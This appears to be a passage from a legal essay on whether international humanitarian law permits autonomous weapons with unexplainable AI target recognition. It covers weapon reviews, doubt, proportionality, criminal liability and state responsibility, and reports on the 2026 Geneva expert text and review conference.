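No treaty forbids an army to use a weapon whose software nobody can explain. International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to such a weapon as to any other, but states wrote down its main rules on attacks in 1977, long before any drone carried a neural network. In *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), Kwik and van Engers find three stages at which those rules assume that somebody can foresee or explain what a weapon does: when a state reviews the weapon, when a commander uses it, and when investigators look into a strike that went wrong. They conclude that a state arguably cannot lawfully use fully opaque AI.

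"Fully opaque" here describes a system that offers no degree of interpretability. A drone with a long trial record and a known list of objects it confuses is a harder case, because its users know a good deal about which objects it flags, even if nobody can interpret its network.

### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether such states must conduct formal reviews. But as Kwik and van Engers point out, an unlawful weapon remains unlawful even if nobody had a duty to review it.

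The main question for reviewers of a drone with a learned recogniser is whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate when fired at Zagreb because soldiers could not direct it at specific targets there. Engineers understood how the rocket worked, so understanding a weapon does not ensure that it passes this test. A drone whose decisions nobody can explain can still pass if it is reliable enough in the conditions it was built for.

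Nobody has settled how reliable a weapon must be. Kwik and van Engers accept that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy, and that one malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful if it performs well overall. But they also cite a stricter view that a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it will behave unforeseeably. They urge states to consider a numerical standard. If "remote" meant one wrongful flag in 10,000 civilian vehicles, reviewers would need the 30,000 error-free trials calculated earlier.

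Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions on where and when it may be used. This suits an opaque drone fairly well, because a lawyer who sees that a recogniser fails on snow can forbid its use there without knowing why it fails. But the lawyer cannot write a condition for a weakness that no trial has revealed.

Software updates make the review harder. When engineers change a written rule, a lawyer can compare the two versions and decide whether the change matters. Comparing a network before and after retraining shows almost nothing, so the lawyer has to wait for new trials. One delegate at the 2026 weapons talks in Geneva stressed the importance of legal reviews that also cover modifications to existing systems, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments are still working out how to conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous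 Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on the subject, which Australia convened.

### Distinction and doubt

Scott Sullivan's essay for the Lieber Institute makes the fullest case that IHL needs explainable AI. He concedes that targeting software has the most promise in distinction, since it may find patterns faster and more accurately than people. But he sees a problem in judging when civilians are taking part in the fighting, because they lose their protection while they do. A US Navy handbook says that international law doesn't define such participation, and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts. Sullivan thinks a commander can hardly do that without knowing what the software based its answer on.

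His argument is much stronger for people than for tanks. A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, so a commander can rely in good faith on a recogniser that has found tanks in hundreds of trials on similar ground. But whether a man on a roof is taking part in hostilities depends on what he is doing and for whom. People looking at the same picture of him may disagree, so testers have no reliable set of right answers to score the software against. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could show an unexplained system to be reliable at this task.

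Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the available information.

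The rule depends on a person's doubt, but the drone produces only a score. A score of 0.91 isn't enough to rule out doubt, because the same drone can be right about nearly everything it flags over an armoured column and wrong about most of what it flags over a market town. If the drone also attacks people, a commander who knows this has serious doubt about every person it will flag in the town, and cannot lawfully let it attack them all. She can reach that conclusion without knowing how the recogniser works.

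Opacity causes a subtler problem when the errors cluster. If the designers have discovered that the drone mistakes front loaders for guns, a commander has reason to doubt every match on farmland. If they haven't, she has no such reason, and her ignorance seems to put her in a better legal position. The law partly closes this loophole by judging commanders on the information they should have taken into account, which Kwik and van Engers say includes the weapon's characteristics. A commander who never asked for the test results can't use that as a defense. But the loophole remains if nobody has discovered the fault and no reasonable test would have revealed it.

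### Proportionality

Sullivan stresses that weighing civilian harm against military advantage means comparing different kinds of thing, and that the advantage of an attack changes with the commander's plans and the course of the battle. Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. Canada requires commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" that the attack will contribute to their aims. If a black box did the weighing, the commander could not know how it had valued the harm or the advantage, and Sullivan fears that reviewers would find its flaws hard to detect even afterwards.

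This is a convincing argument against handing the weighing to software. But the recognisers described so far only flag vehicles, and the commander has to judge proportionality before launch. Suppose records show that one in 50 of a drone's strikes on armoured vehicles in open country harmed a bystander, and a commander sends it after three vehicles that are shelling a village. She can expect about a 6% chance of harming at least one bystander, which she must weigh against an obvious military advantage. She can form this expectation honestly and reasonably without knowing whether the recogniser responds to turrets or shadows.

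But she cannot revise it. If the vehicles stop firing and their crews begin to surrender, a drone without a radio link will attack them anyway. Sullivan is right that military advantage can change, but this difficulty comes from the drone's autonomy, not its opacity, since a drone that ran on a rule anyone could read would also attack the surrendering crews.

### Precautions

Sullivan argues that a commander cannot easily fulfil the duty to verify a target without knowing which information led the software to select it and how the software weighed that information. He adds that some interpret the duty of constant care as requiring situational awareness at all times.

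Explanations can help verify a target, but a second camera is often better, for the reasons given in the section on users. So when a drone has an operator and a working link, the duty to verify supports more sensors and more time more strongly than it supports explainable software.

If the drone chooses its target out of contact, the commander can rely only on earlier intelligence about the area and on the drone's trial record. Whether she has done everything feasible depends on the alternatives. She probably hasn't if she could have used a drone with a video link or waited an hour for a reconnaissance flight, but she may have if jamming ruled out the link and the tanks were about to attack.

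The same rules require attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, which leads to the most awkward objection to a legal duty of explainability. If a readable recogniser finds as many tanks as an opaque one but makes twice as many false identifications, the duty to minimise harm is a reason to choose the opaque one. Kwik and van Engers acknowledge that better performance might save more lives, and call for more debate about how to balance performance against explainability. Their best reply is that the army knows both error rates only from trials, and that the opaque recogniser could become much worse without warning on a different battlefield.

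The two lawyers ask less of commanders than their paper's title suggests. They don't think anyone can reasonably be expected to interpret an algorithm while lives are at stake. They think a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand, and they cite the view that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. They want designers to examine the algorithm more deeply beforehand and pass on what they find. By their account, the crews in the Patriot accidents in Iraq didn't know about the system's weaknesses because its designers had paid too little attention to them.

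A reliable drone whose decisions are unexplained can therefore satisfy the rules on attack when it strikes objects that are military by nature, in conditions like those of its trials, with few civilians nearby. The further a mission departs from those circumstances, the harder it is for a commander to justify what she expected the attack to do.

### Proving a crime

States have to prosecute the gravest violations of IHL, and prosecutors have to prove what the accused had in mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The 1977 protocol uses the word "wilfully", which the Yugoslav tribunal's trial judges in the Galić case read as including recklessness but not mere negligence. In the last section's example, the designers carelessly reported a misleading average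 for tractors. That alone would not make them war criminals under either standard.

The officials described in the previous section, who approve thousands of flights, can be almost certain that one will kill a civilian by mistake, just as any general who approves thousands of artillery strikes can be almost certain that a shell will go astray. Such statistics are better evidence of moral responsibility than of a crime. Even if this means the officials know that the deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events, the war crime of attacking civilians also requires somebody to direct an attack against them.

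A financial case shows why prosecutors need evidence of intent. Michael Coscia, an American trader, used an algorithm to place false orders that misled the market. The court that upheld his conviction in 2017 relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for the program to do this. Kwik and van Engers cite a commentator who doubts that the prosecution could have succeeded without that testimony. If Coscia had told a learning program only to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, he could have said that he never intended it to do so.

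The parallel with a drone is close. If investigators found "ambulance" on the list of object classes, they would have evidence equivalent to Coscia's request. If the list said only "military vehicle" and the network had come to include ambulances, their evidence would be much weaker. Kwik and van Engers worry that high opacity would protect designers and users by keeping them ignorant, but each known mistake weakens this protection. Once the software is known to have mistaken an ambulance for a target, a commander who sends the same version over another hospital road knows it may do so again.

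Causation raises a similar difficulty. If a gust of wind blows a missile into a block of flats, the law can still treat the person who fired it as the cause if a reasonable person could have foreseen this. When nobody can establish why a drone struck, a court cannot easily say whether the cause was foreseeable. The cause might have been the light, a faulty setting, or enemy soldiers who had disguised their lorries, leading the drone to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. Courts could impose strict liability, which does not require the prosecution to prove fault, but Kwik and van Engers note that several writers reject this for armed forces.

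Prosecutors don't always need to establish why a drone misidentified a target, though. If a commander sent a drone over a crowded market knowing that most of the targets it flagged there would be wrong, the case against her rests on what she knew before launch, not on which feature of a stallholder's van the network responded to. The cause of the error matters most in less blatant cases, where the defence is that the mission looked safe and something went wrong that no one can explain.

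### What the state owes

The state's responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and if it violates the rules, it must pay compensation where the case demands it. A government cannot escape responsibility by saying that the drone made the choice, since its soldiers launched the drone.

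Somebody still has to show that the state broke a rule, and IHL doesn't penalise reasonable mistakes made in good faith. A government can therefore admit that its drone killed the farmer, say truthfully that nobody knows why, and deny any violation. To refute that denial, the family would have to show what the army should have known or tested, and the army holds the evidence. States sometimes pay compensation without admitting a violation, as the United States did for the people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

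Governments also have a duty to stop violations from recurring. Kwik and van Engers conclude that after a malfunction, the user must find and correct the cause, or withdraw the weapon if that isn't possible. Taken literally, this rule would ground every drone with the same software after one unexplained strike on a tractor. A restriction can sometimes be enough. If engineers can reproduce the error with pictures of similar tractors, the army can keep the drone away from farmland. If they can't, the army has no basis for deciding which places to avoid, and withdrawal is much easier to defend than another launch.

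### Official secrecy

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of opaque algorithms and government secrecy a "double black box". Officials can't fully see how the algorithm works, and the public, and often legislators and judges, can't see what the officials are doing with it. The secrecy is harder to excuse than the algorithm's opacity because a government can lift it whenever it chooses.

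Sullivan points out that the legality of an action under IHL often depends on whether the state's explanation is true. If a state says that its drone attacked a military lorry and that the crew took every precaution, outsiders would need the drone's settings, test results and log to check the claim. Armies will seldom make checking as easy as the makers of the unencrypted Zaporizhzhia drones did. In September 2026 Türkiye stated for the record in Geneva that it did not read the expert group's text as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

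Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because an enemy who knew which vehicles a recogniser misses would paint his own to match. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the information from a judge or legislator with a security clearance. A defence ministry could show them the threshold, the permitted area and the record of errors without publishing any of it. It can provide that record only if the army has kept one and noted which strikes relied on software.

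### American policy

The best-known national rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and to follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which comes closer to requiring explainability than anything in IHL. However, it does not require anyone to be able to explain a particular strike, and because it is a policy, the department can change it.

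*미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, an account of a Washington Post investigation in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. The new version was not public by 26 September, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it would keep the wording on human judgement and explanation.

Other Western documents had already moved away from explainability, as Sullivan noted in 2024. NATO's first AI strategy listed "explainability and traceability" among its principles, but the revised strategy set no specific goals for explainability. The American-led Political Declaration on military AI of November 2023 doesn't mention explainability. It calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, which describe how people built a system rather than why it gave a certain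 answer.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on the "elements of an instrument" named in its mandate, meaning material for a possible agreement. The group adopted its report early on 5 September.

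The drafts explicitly addressed opacity. During the last session, one delegate supported requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, along with provisions on unintentional bias and automation bias. Another welcomed the introduction of "predictability, explainability and traceability", according to a United Nations transcript, and wanted realistic tests because the algorithms might be biased.

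The adopted text omits most of those words. It has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, as Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group also cut references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The listed deletions don't include the clauses on bias, but that is weak evidence that those clauses remained.

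Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays the Washington Post's account of how this happened, which relied on three anonymous sources familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers on each side, worked on the text for some 15 hours behind closed doors. They also removed a clause requiring a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, but the deletions themselves match what Human Rights Watch found. The Post observed that the deleted safeguards resembled parts of Directive 3000.09, which Washington had set for its own forces.

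Part of the idea remains. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting a few days later. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This requirement concerns what a weapon will do, not how its software works, so in the terms used here it is closer to predictability than to understandability. An army could meet it with a thorough record of trials, even for a drone whose decisions it cannot explain.

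The text also says that, however people exercise control, they must judge which measures are necessary to comply with IHL and carry them out. Ireland and Norway pressed for this sentence for days, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended. The sentence could protect civilians from an opaque drone better than the word "explainability" would have, because it makes someone responsible for narrowing the drone's area of operation or shortening its flight.

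Delegates fought hardest over the definition. It excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. Pakistan feared that a profile, such as anyone in uniform with a rifle, might count as such a group, which would exclude drones that select targets by profile. Along with the ICRC and several other states, it asked for the wording "group of specific targets" but did not get it. Before the adoption, however, the chair put on record that the adopted phrase means a grouping that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If the software chooses targets from within a category, he said, the weapon still falls under the definition. On his reading, a Molniya that searched for any propane tank would be covered. A government that preferred the reading Pakistan feared could answer that the chair's explanation is not part of the text.

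He also said that the definition depends on a system's capabilities rather than its intended purpose. This would help with the Hornet, whose operators may or may not approve its targets. If it can select and attack targets by itself, investigators can apply the text without first establishing which mode the crew used.

None of this creates new duties yet. Türkiye said it would join the consensus only because the text did not change existing rights and obligations, and that each "must" applied to a state only to the extent of the obligations it already had.

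### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. That figure overstates support for a treaty, since an instrument need not be binding. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that over 100 states wanted new law.

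Russia led the opposition. At the September preparatory meeting it had said that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that such weapons might reduce harm. It accepted that humans must control them, but wanted each state to decide how. Both sides agree that existing law applies fully, but that law leaves questions open for an opaque drone, such as how remote a "remote possibility" of unforeseen behaviour has to be, or how much doubt a high score removes.

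The United States also opposed a binding agreement, though accounts of its conduct differ. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, presents the two countries as partners in weakening the text. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the United States sought wording that everyone could accept. These accounts could both be true if the United States wanted an agreement without obligations. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which all develop weapons with AI, also preferred a non-binding outcome, according to Antena 3.

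Løvold describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

Under the final mandate, a group of experts will work on an instrument until 2028 and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to binding rules is "still open". Any party can block such rules, because the decision will again require consensus. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the president of the conference told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons IHL can prohibit and which it can only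 regulate.

The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Before the conference, it had asked states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on whether users can foresee a weapon's effects. A drone with an unreadable network might stay lawful if it attacked only tanks in a small area much like the one where it was tested, but the same drone over an unfamiliar town probably would not. Both cases would depend on how the treaty defined "unpredictable", and the September text no longer contains the word "predictable".

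States that want such a ban could negotiate it outside the convention, as others did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need the consent of states that oppose the ban, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia would be unlikely to join.
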